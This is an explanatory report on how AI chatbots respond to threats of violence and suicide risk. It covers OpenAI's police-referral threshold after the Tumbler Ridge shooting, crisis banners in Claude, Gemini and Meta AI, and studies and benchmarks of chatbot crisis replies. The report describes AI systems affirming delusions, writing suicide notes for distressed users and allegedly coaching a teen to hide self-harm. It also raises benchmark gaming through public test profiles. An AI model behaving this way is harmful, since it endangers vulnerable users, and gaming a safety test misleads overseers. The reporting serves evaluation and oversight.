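Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an automated system had flagged her descriptions of gun violence and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. The company saw no "credible or imminent planning" and so decided against calling, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

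OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that too much enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if police arrive unannounced, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). That is a good reason for caution, but in June 2025 OpenAI had few options between a ban and a police report. Its alerts to parents began that September and at first concerned self-harm.

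The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that she had used a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public. Even a ban that works does little to protect a potential victim, since the user can continue planning elsewhere, where OpenAI can't see what they write.

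### Was the threshold wrong, or did OpenAI misapply it?

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a US federal court on 21 September 2026. Bereziuk reports in *Canadian province files lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* that the province alleges the review team found a "credible, specific risk of harm to others" and recommended a police report, which the company declined to make. O'Leary had told Solomon that OpenAI did not identify credible and imminent planning.

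The two accounts could both be true, since a risk can be specific without being imminent. If the reviewers were worried but the case didn't meet the rules because the risk wasn't imminent, OpenAI needed different criteria. If the case met the existing criteria and managers overruled the reviewers, looser criteria alone wouldn't solve the problem.

Outsiders can't settle this without the conversations. OpenAI has refused to share the chat history with the province, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). It has also gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to the Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

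The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so a reviewer who applied an imminence test strictly might have rejected the case even if they had known when the attack would happen. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. Evidence of an interest in gun violence might have changed how they saw those visits, or it might only have led to another visit with the same result.

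### What changed after the shooting

O'Leary wrote in a letter on 26 February that under its current criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account now. But the company had loosened those criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have found this account in time, and would be sensible whenever a company loosens its criteria.

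She promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds that trigger automated flags. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for these measures, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Altman later apologised to the town for the failure to alert police.

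OpenAI has since added responses that stop short of a police report. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. On 30 October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account.

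Ending the chat could interrupt someone who is using ChatGPT to rehearse an attack. But it also ends any attempt to calm them down, which O'Leary had called a priority, and cuts off further evidence that might justify a referral. It would be better for OpenAI to have a person check such chats promptly, but the announcement, as Constantin reports it, doesn't include that step.

### Over 200 referrals in three months

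OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Referrals are therefore rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The number of referrals doesn't show whether they are accurate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no number for an earlier quarter. Readers can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals, or how many were false alarms. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The most useful additions would be the number of flags staff reviewed and what the police found, though the police may not always tell the company.

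OpenAI also publishes a count of emergency requests, in which the authorities ask it for user data, unlike referrals, which OpenAI initiates. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026.

In one publicly reported referral, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report citing the German newspaper Bild. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company informed the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. A court sentenced the man to eight years' probation and banned him from contacting the woman or owning firearms. Nobody can know whether he would have acted, but this looks like the kind of case the procedure should catch. It was also an easy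 case, because he explicitly threatened a particular person.

### Objections, and OpenAI's replies

Many users learned from OpenAI's August 2025 post that it might report them to the police, and some were furious. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* noted that Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy people expect with a therapist or lawyer. Critics also feared that reporting would expand under government pressure. OpenAI responds that its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. These limits protect users against careless staff, but they don't address the worry that OpenAI will gradually report more kinds of speech. OpenAI has already changed its criteria for reporting, although there was a good argument for that change.

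Al-Sibai also raised the possibility of "swatting", in which someone makes false threats in another person's name so that armed police raid that person's home. OpenAI had not answered her questions when she published, and its April 2026 account doesn't mention impersonation. A reviewer who reads an account's whole history may spot a fake, but a new account has little history.

In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, heise online asked which country's police OpenAI would contact, and doubted that it could reach the user's local force unless the user shared their location. The Florida case suggests a partial answer, since a national agency can pass a report to local investigators. The direct contact promised to Canada should also help there. Neither explains what OpenAI does when it doesn't know the user's country.

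The reviewers' qualifications are a further concern. In 2025 OpenAI described them as a small team trained on its usage policies, but knowing those policies is a different skill from judging whether someone is dangerous. OpenAI has partly addressed this by bringing in mental health and behavioural experts, but they see only the cases that a reviewer recognises as difficult. According to TechCentral.ie, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says monitoring software may also disproportionately flag members of minority groups because of biases in its training data. OpenAI could test for this by comparing how often reviewers dismiss flags on different groups of users, if it can do so without collecting more personal data.

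Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks OpenAI's high threshold "sounds quite reasonable", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He wants companies to be much more open about their standards, so that learning them doesn't require a meeting with a minister. OpenAI could publish its error rates and the general factors it considers without helping anyone evade its standards, though very detailed criteria might teach a few people what to avoid writing.

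### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced the same conflict between confidentiality and safety for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him, but nobody warned Tarasoff.

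In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient presents a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Rules vary in other US states, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

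The duty in this form requires a professional relationship, a serious threat and an identifiable victim. OpenAI doesn't meet the first condition. The law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but a therapist's "special relationship" with the patient creates an exception. A chatbot has no such relationship with its users under current law, according to Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder cited by TechCentral.ie. Sharma also argues that therapists are licensed and trained to assess threats, while AI companies lack both the expertise and the professional accountability.

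Another reason for the duty is that the therapist knows about a danger the victim may be unaware of, and can do something about it. This reason applies much better to OpenAI, which is in the same position once a reviewer has read a credible threat. That gives OpenAI a strong moral reason to act, even if the law doesn't yet require it to.

Turning this into a legal duty would be harder, because OpenAI's staff read only a small part of what users write, whereas a therapist hears everything a patient says in a session. If liability began when an employee read a threat, OpenAI would have an incentive to read less. If it began with an automated flag, OpenAI might protect itself by sending the police thousands of weak cases.

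OpenAI's criteria are broader than the Californian rule in one respect. They don't require a user to discuss a target, so they can cover a planned school shooting in which the attacker may not name anyone. But OpenAI, unlike the rule, describes no step for warning the person under threat, although Tarasoff's death shows that telling the police may not be enough. The company would often be unable to give a warning, because a user who writes about "my ex" may never mention her name.

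### Threats in therapy apps

Woebot and Wysa resemble therapists more closely than ChatGPT does, but their published crisis procedures offer less protection to third parties. Neither company's description of its procedure includes a police referral or a separate response to threats against others. Wysa might still refer a user to the police, but it would have little information to give them about an anonymous user.

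Apps supplied by an institution can offer more protection. The Alongside app alerts school staff to threats, and Wysa may report emergencies, which could include threats, to an employer or health service.

In a state with a Tarasoff rule, a therapist who uses Wysa Copilot may also have a legal duty to act if the record of an incident shows that a patient has threatened someone. But the therapist might not see the record until the next appointment.

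## Claude, Gemini and Meta AI: crisis responses in other assistants

Claude and Gemini show a panel of helplines when a conversation suggests that the user may be suicidal. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor Google says that it alerts anyone else. Meta AI also refers users to helplines, and since July 2026 Meta has alerted some parents when their teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. None of the three offers adults anything like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact.

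### Claude's banner

Claude has two separate systems for responding to suicidal users. The language model writes a reply, and Anthropic trains the model to be supportive and to point the user towards a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. A classifier also scans the conversation and determines whether a banner with crisis resources appears. According to Anthropic's user help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly".

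According to Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the classifier is meant to detect people expressing suicidal thoughts, people asking how to help someone else in distress, and fiction centred on suicide. A novelist writing about suicide may therefore see the banner quite often. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone.

The banner shows helplines for the user's location from ThroughLine's directory, which covers more than 170 countries. It may also link to a safety plan tool from Koko, a non-profit. The tool takes about five minutes and includes ways to make the user's surroundings safer, the step missing from Wysa's description of its own plan. Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier and to contact a helpline if they are already in crisis. That is good advice, though many people will first learn of the tool from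 a banner that appears when they are struggling.

Claude's banner has no confirmation step, so users see the helplines before they can dismiss them. Users who declined Woebot's offer never saw a helpline number.

After the banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. This avoids showing it repeatedly to a novelist, but a user whose condition worsens an hour later won't see a new one. Claude can still mention a helpline in its reply.

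### What a fixed panel can and can't do

When a language model writes the whole crisis response, as in ChatGPT, the user gets a helpline number only if the model includes one, and the model's judgement can weaken over a long conversation. A fixed panel adds a scripted element to a general-purpose assistant. People choose its contents in advance, so nothing the user types can change the wording, and the software determines only whether to show it. Claude's classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a user who presents a real plan as a story should still see the panel, even if the model treats the plan as fiction.

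Using both a classifier and the model gives the product two chances to detect a crisis. If each missed 10% of crises and their errors were unrelated, only 1% of users in crisis would get no helpline. In practice the figure would be higher, because each is more likely to miss a veiled remark that the other has missed.

Claude's crisis banner controls much less of the conversation than a scripted flow does. In the trial of Woebot with a language model, flagged messages never reached the model. In Claude, the model keeps replying alongside the banner, so a correct helpline number could appear next to a harmful answer. A banner also can't be used to ask a follow-up question, and Anthropic doesn't describe a different version for someone with a suicide plan for that night.

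### Anthropic's tests of Claude's replies

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from three tests of how its models respond to conversations about suicide and self-harm. One used single messages that the company had written, and another used conversations of several turns. The third used real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. A newer model continued these conversations as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder for the model to change course.

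The table gives the share of responses that Anthropic judged appropriate.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored almost perfectly on single messages but failed 44% of the longer scenarios. A company that ran only the single-message test would have missed the problem, which is what the Raines allege happened with GPT-4o. Length may not explain the whole drop, because in the longer test Anthropic also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing.

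The newer models did much better, but Anthropic did not publish scores for the ambiguous cases in its single-message test, such as indirect expressions of distress. It published scores only for messages with clear risk and for harmless requests. The tests also covered only the model's replies, not the banner. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but it gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

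Anthropic ran the tests without Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation on claude.ai. Real users might therefore get better replies than the ones scored in the tests.

Later Claude models have not improved steadily. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in the models' responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, but said changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with them. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in safety tests that included user wellbeing, though some of its answers on harm reduction were too long and too detailed. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's safety results mixed compared with Mythos 5's, and again found that the system prompt helped.

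A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, but the change protects only people who use the product with that prompt. Developers who build other apps on the same model have to write their own instructions. They would probably also need their own banner, since Anthropic describes the classifier only for its consumer product. Losing the banner may matter more than losing the prompt, because Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that apart from resource banners, chatbot apps were not generally safer than the models that developers access directly.

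### Gemini's panel stays on screen

Google redesigned Gemini's crisis panel in April 2026. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe two levels of response. If a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a module headed "Help is available". If the conversation suggests a potential crisis related to suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a simpler panel with one-touch access to a crisis line. In the United States, the user can call, text or chat with a crisis worker, or open the 988 website, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*.

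The option to contact a crisis line then stays available for the rest of the conversation. This seems better than Claude's two-hour gap, because people considering suicide are often ambivalent, and someone who ignores the panel at first may want it twenty minutes later. The option resembles Wysa's permanent SOS button, except that the panel appears only after Gemini detects a possible crisis.

Jones Bell and Richardson don't explain whether a separate classifier or Gemini's main model triggers the panel. The difference matters in long conversations because, if the main model decides, anything that weakens its judgement could also keep the panel from appearing.

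A panel is also only as useful as the service it leads to. Anthropic warns that callers may have to wait when demand is high, and suggests trying text, chat or another helpline. Google is addressing this more directly through its charitable arm, Google.org, which has promised helplines worldwide $30 million over three years to increase their capacity.

### No alerts to parents from Gemini yet

Parents can manage a child's access to Gemini through Google's Family Link, and Google filters what Gemini tells minors. But as of early November 2026, Gemini could not report a worrying chat to a parent, according to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026).

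Schenck and AssembleDebug found signs of a parental alert for self-harm in the code of Google's Android app. One unreleased message to the child reads, "Your parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself". Google may never release the feature, and the code doesn't show whether a person would review a chat before the alert went out. Schenck and AssembleDebug wonder whether the notice would stop teenagers from mentioning self-harm at all. ChatGPT's notice to users with a trusted contact carries a similar risk.

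Without alerts, parents may not learn that their child is discussing suicide with an AI. In a lawsuit filed in California that month, a North Carolina couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI on a school laptop, according to The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts*. The parents found out from her school rather than from Google. They also say the AI failed to direct her to real help and coached her to hide her self-harm.

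These are allegations, and Google says it is reviewing them. The girl often used AI Mode, a feature of Google Search, so the case isn't a direct test of the panel in the Gemini app. Google says its AI search features also include the hotline information it shows in Search. If so, the court may have to consider whether she saw that information, and whether a hotline number on the screen was enough for a child who kept returning to the subject for months.

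### Meta AI alerts supervising parents

Meta AI refers teenagers who mention suicide or self-harm to helplines and encourages them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult. In Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company announced that it would also alert parents who use its supervision tools. The steps are:

1. A dedicated AI system looks for chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, including subtle references.
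2. A person reviews every flagged chat.
3. If the teenager seems to be at risk, or their intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent and provides expert advice on how to talk about it.

Meta accepts that its alerts will sometimes alarm parents for no reason. Its threshold for sending them appears to be lower than OpenAI's, which requires reviewers to find signs of acute distress. Like OpenAI, Meta doesn't describe any check on whether it is safe to tell the parent.

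Meta's alerts to parents began on Instagram in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. On 29 October 2026 Meta extended them to Meta AI on Facebook and Messenger, according to RTV Slon's Bosnian report *Meta širi upozorenja roditeljima na Facebook i Messenger*. Parents receive a message by email, text or WhatsApp, and a notification in the app. The alert doesn't include what the teenager wrote, according to Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

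Meta also alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period, according to *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Waiting for several searches is reasonable because a single search reveals little about why the teenager made it. A chat usually gives more context, and for chat alerts Meta describes no requirement that a teenager raise the subject more than once.

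As with ChatGPT, parents who haven't set up supervision receive no alerts. Meta ties its human review to the period when it is still improving detection, so it may eventually let the software send alerts without review. RTV Slon reported in October that staff were still checking the chats. Removing this review would make alerts faster, but Meta should first publish how often its reviewers reject a flag.

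### Meta's plan to call emergency services

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide. It would cover adults as well as teenagers. This would go further than OpenAI, which said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Meta announced the plan in July 2026 without a launch date.

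The company already makes similar referrals for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and says it made over 19,000 worldwide in 2025. It doesn't say what responders found. This experience will help with the practical side, but many people regard a chat with an assistant as private, unlike a post written for others to read.

### Who reads a flagged conversation?

Meta and OpenAI both say that people review self-harm flags, at least for users whose parents or chosen contacts might be alerted. Anthropic doesn't mention such a review in its protocol, its help page or its December 2025 post, and Google doesn't mention one in its April 2026 announcement. People at either company may still read these conversations, but users have no way to know.

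Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns that don't come from its classifier, such as reports from users or third parties. Staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is, but Anthropic doesn't specify what they can do after that. As far as the company's protocol explains, the classifier prompts only a banner.

Anthropic says that Claude is for adults only. If a user mentions being under 18, classifiers flag the account for review, and Anthropic disables it if it confirms that the user is a minor. A 16-year-old who mentions both their age and suicidal thoughts could lose access to the chat in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic could prevent this by having someone consider the suicidal thoughts before closing the account and by including a helpline in the closing message.

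### The example user in Claude

An adult who writes that they do not want to wake up tomorrow has a fair chance of seeing Claude's banner, because the classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts and Anthropic prefers false alarms to missed cases. However, the company has published no results for phrases like this one. In the United States, the banner would offer 988 by phone or text, and perhaps the safety plan, without requiring the user to confirm anything.

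When the user writes that they did not mean it, the banner would not appear again for about two hours, so the rest of the response depends on the model. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers, it kept to its crisis response even when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Claude may therefore be less likely than Wysa to drop the matter, and it might ask whether the user is having thoughts of suicide. But it has less reason to persist after a single ambiguous remark than after a clear disclosure.

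Anthropic does not describe any step in which a person reads the exchange or contacts anyone about it, so Claude's protocol would end if the user closed the app after the retraction.

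## What tests of both kinds of product have found

There is little good evidence on whether therapy apps or general-purpose assistants respond better to someone in crisis. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, from 2025, general language models did better than five therapy bots, but the test used only ten prompts and gave the language models an advantage. Most other tests cover mainly one kind of product and usually score only what the chatbot writes.

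### Twenty-nine chatbots and an escalating crisis

In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski gave 29 chatbots a series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, that progressed from low mood to an imminent suicide attempt. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers checked whether each chatbot reacted consistently and responsibly, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and was clear about its limitations. None of the chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response. More than half gave marginally sufficient answers, and nearly half gave inadequate ones.

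The researchers' university says all 29 products in the sample were apps advertised as mental health support, but the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes them as a mix of general-purpose and mental health chatbots. The overall figures don't separate the two kinds, so they can't show which did better.

The most common problem was giving the wrong emergency number. Most of the chatbots gave numbers meant for the United States, and even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half could provide the right one. A chatbot could recognise that a user in Poland was in crisis and still give them a number that doesn't work. Companies can fix this fairly easily with a directory of helplines by country, like the one behind Claude's banner.

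The researchers set a strict standard: Pichowicz wants a chatbot to say outright that it can't help and that the user should call professionals immediately. That response is right for someone about to attempt suicide, but it could feel like a rejection to someone with a passing wish to be dead. The finding that no chatbot was adequate therefore partly reflects a view about wording that other clinicians may not share.

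An escalating series also ends with the easiest case to recognise. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of eleven studies, concludes that chatbots agreed adequately with experts about the highest and lowest levels of risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. Many real disclosures are similarly ambiguous, such as a remark about not wanting to wake up tomorrow.

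### Five therapy bots against general models

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) sent the same ten messages to commercial therapy bots and general language models. The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message had a yes-or-no question, based on clinical guidelines, for judging whether the reply was appropriate. For a message that hinted at suicide, for example, the question was whether the chatbot had supplied information the user could act on.

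The five bots were Serena, Pi, Noni from the online therapy platform 7 Cups, and two bots named "Therapist", one from OpenAI's GPT Store and one from Character.ai, where users chat with invented characters. Together they answered about 50% of the messages appropriately. Noni did worst, at about 40%, although it was the only one offered on a platform dedicated to therapy.

The general models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They scored below 80% overall and around 80% on the messages about suicide. The therapy bots did significantly worse than GPT-4o and the smallest Llama 3.1 model, but not significantly worse than the two larger Llama models. In a separate experiment, 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time.

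These results are a weak basis for ranking products. Each bot answered each message only once, so a single reply changed its score by ten percentage points, and only ten of the 50 replies concerned suicide. Moore and colleagues also gave the general models a system prompt summarising clinical guidelines, which greatly improved their performance, but couldn't change the commercial bots' instructions. GPT-4o's results therefore reflect expert instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users did not have.

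The bots were also a poor sample of purpose-built therapy apps. Moore and colleagues left out chatbots that weren't open to the public or that they couldn't confirm used a language model, and none of the five was Woebot or Wysa. A "Therapist" character on a general platform may have little in common with an app whose crisis script clinicians have approved. The study does show that a chatbot presented as a therapist can still give unsafe replies.

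### Assistants against companion bots

Companion bots, which companies offer for friendship or role play, are a third kind of product. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 of them with ten general-purpose assistants. The study excluded chatbots developed explicitly for mental health, so it can't be used to compare assistants with therapy apps.

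One researcher posed as an adolescent and had three conversations with every chatbot, one each about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

| Rating | Assistants (30 conversations) | Companion bots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
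| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 93.3% | 42.2% |

The companion bots did much worse than the assistants even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. All ten assistants came from companies with a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companion bots did.

This gap could also explain some of the poor results in Moore and colleagues' comparison, because a therapist character on Character.ai is closer to a companion bot than to Wysa. Grouping such characters with clinically designed apps would make therapy apps in general look worse than they are.

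The assistants recognised the need for further care in 27 of 30 conversations but named a specific resource in only 22. Brewster and colleagues finished their analysis in July 2025, before OpenAI introduced its parental controls and began sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

### Explicit statements and gradual signs

Most studies of how chatbots respond to suicide-related messages use a single scripted prompt and rate the reply, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. This method makes products easy to compare, but it doesn't show how they respond when a user reveals the danger slowly.

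Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) used both approaches. Its assessors worked with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta AI running Llama 4, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. The conversations covered much the same conditions as the later assessment of therapy apps.

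All four assistants had improved at responding to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. They generally gave crisis resources, took the statement seriously and encouraged the user to contact a trusted adult. In longer conversations, their performance fell sharply:

- Gemini responded "That's fantastic" when a tester with symptoms of psychosis described a personal crystal ball.
- ChatGPT treated an imagined relationship with a celebrity as ordinary relationship distress and offered grounding techniques, although the tester had described hallucinations and paranoid beliefs.
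- Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating when a tester mentioned vomiting after meals, but dropped it when the tester blamed an upset stomach.
- Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs, but it also tended to look for a physical explanation when a tester had pain after eating.

Meta AI let the user end the inquiry by denying the problem, as Wysa did with its "You misunderstood" exit, so this fault is not limited to scripted products.

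Tests from 2026 suggest that AI models still respond better to explicit distress than to veiled distress. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours related to mental health. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. They improved most when the crisis was clear and direct, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

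But most models too readily wrote farewell notes or fiction about suicide for users whose distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are poor at detecting such distress and will "still help with the task". General-purpose assistants are particularly exposed to this problem because people often use them for writing.

### Why the two Common Sense Media assessments can't be compared directly

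Therapy apps had similar problems in Common Sense Media's May 2026 assessment. Wysa, for instance, responded as enthusiastically as Gemini to a tester's claim to see the future. This suggests that marketing a product for mental health does not by itself prevent these problems, though it doesn't show that the two kinds of product fail equally often.

The assessments were months apart, and companies changed their products in between. In the later assessment, the testers also posed as children as young as eight, while the earlier one was about teenagers.

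The assessors also judged different parts of the protocol. In November, Common Sense Media judged only the chatbot's own replies, excluding parental notification and other safety measures. The testers had switched on ChatGPT's parental controls, but an alert to a parent would not have improved its result. In May, phone calls from staff counted in favour of Alongside and Sonar. The ratings are therefore not directly comparable, because only the school products could get credit for help outside the chat.

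### How VERA-MH works

Assessments by people are slow, and a company may replace its model before they are published. VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, is an automated alternative developed at Spring Health, a US mental health company. It covers only suicide risk in its present form. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

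1. A language model plays the user, following one of 100 profiles that clinicians have checked. Of these simulated users, 30% are at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at no risk. They also differ in how openly they talk about it.
2. The simulated user has two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long.
3. Another language model, acting as judge, reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes-or-no. Questions about the most serious failures come first.
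4. The answers determine five ratings: whether the chatbot detected risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of what AI should do. The possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal, and high potential for harm, or not relevant.

A full test of one chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026, so even a small app company could afford it.

Belli and colleagues ran the VERA-MH test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score. This keeps a good average from hiding a dangerous weakness, but they acknowledge that it makes models harder to compare. They didn't test a therapy app, though they intend VERA-MH for both kinds of product.

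### What agreement of 0.81 means

The test is useful only if the automated judge identifies the same problems as a clinician. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked this on an earlier version of the test with ten user profiles. They simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation, using the same criteria as the judge.

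The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between GPT-4o as the judge and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. The 0.81 means that the two disagreed 19% as much as chance would predict, not that they agreed 81% of the time.

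A majority rating is easier to agree with because it removes some individual errors, so the higher figure also doesn't mean that the judge was better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

For a safety test, the judge's misses matter more than its overall agreement. In 106 cases, a majority of the clinicians rated a chatbot's behaviour as having high potential for harm. The judge flagged between 82 and 90 of these, depending on the model used, and missed 15 to 23%. A company's automated test could therefore pass a conversation that clinicians would consider dangerous.

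The clinicians sometimes disagreed too, most often with one seeing best practice where another saw high potential for harm. This can happen because changing the answer to a single question may be enough to move the rating from one extreme to the other.

Outside clinicians might also agree less. All six raters and all the researchers worked for Spring Health, and the raters had trained together on the criteria. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated agreement. They have published their code and conversations, so others can repeat the work.

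### Chatbots noticed the risk but often didn't ask about it

Each of the 90 conversations received three clinician ratings on each point, making 270 per point. Clinicians found that the chatbot had failed to notice the risk in only four ratings, but in 144 (53%) they found a serious failure to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 41 (15%), they found that the chatbot had failed to give a specific, valid crisis service open around the clock. In ten (4%), they found that it had shared information about potential suicide methods.

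In these simulations, the models rarely failed to detect distress but often failed to ask a confirmation question. A scripted app has an advantage here. Wysa, for example, always asks the question once its software has flagged a message, whereas a language model may recognise distress and respond with sympathy and advice without asking.

VERA-MH's criteria require only limited persistence, however. If an adult writes that they do not want to wake up tomorrow and then says they did not mean it, the chatbot should ask at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or safety. If the user denies such thoughts, the judge can treat guidance to human care as not relevant, so the chatbot may not be marked down for leaving out a helpline. Common Sense Media's assessors wanted apps to ask again after the first "no". A product could therefore do well on VERA-MH even if it accepts a false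 denial from a user who is in danger.

### How realistic the simulated users are

The simulated users may also be easier to interpret than real ones. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians gave them an average rating of 2.9 out of 5 for how realistically they communicated, and noticed that the simulated users tended to repeat themselves.

More seriously, the simulated users often didn't follow their instructions about how much to disclose. Clinicians' ratings of users' openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, although most mismatches were by one level. That matters because a test of veiled disclosures needs users who are reliably vague. The judge's ratings also matched the clinicians' more closely when users were open about suicidal thoughts or in imminent danger, so the judge may be least reliable when risk is hardest to detect.

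Belli and colleagues have since increased the number of profiles from ten to 100 and changed the simulation to reduce repetition, but the 0.81 figure applies to the earlier version. All the profiles in that version were of adults, and the current test is only in English and mainly reflects life in the United States. Because the profiles are public, a company could tune its chatbot to them without making it safer for anyone else.

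### What happens outside the conversation

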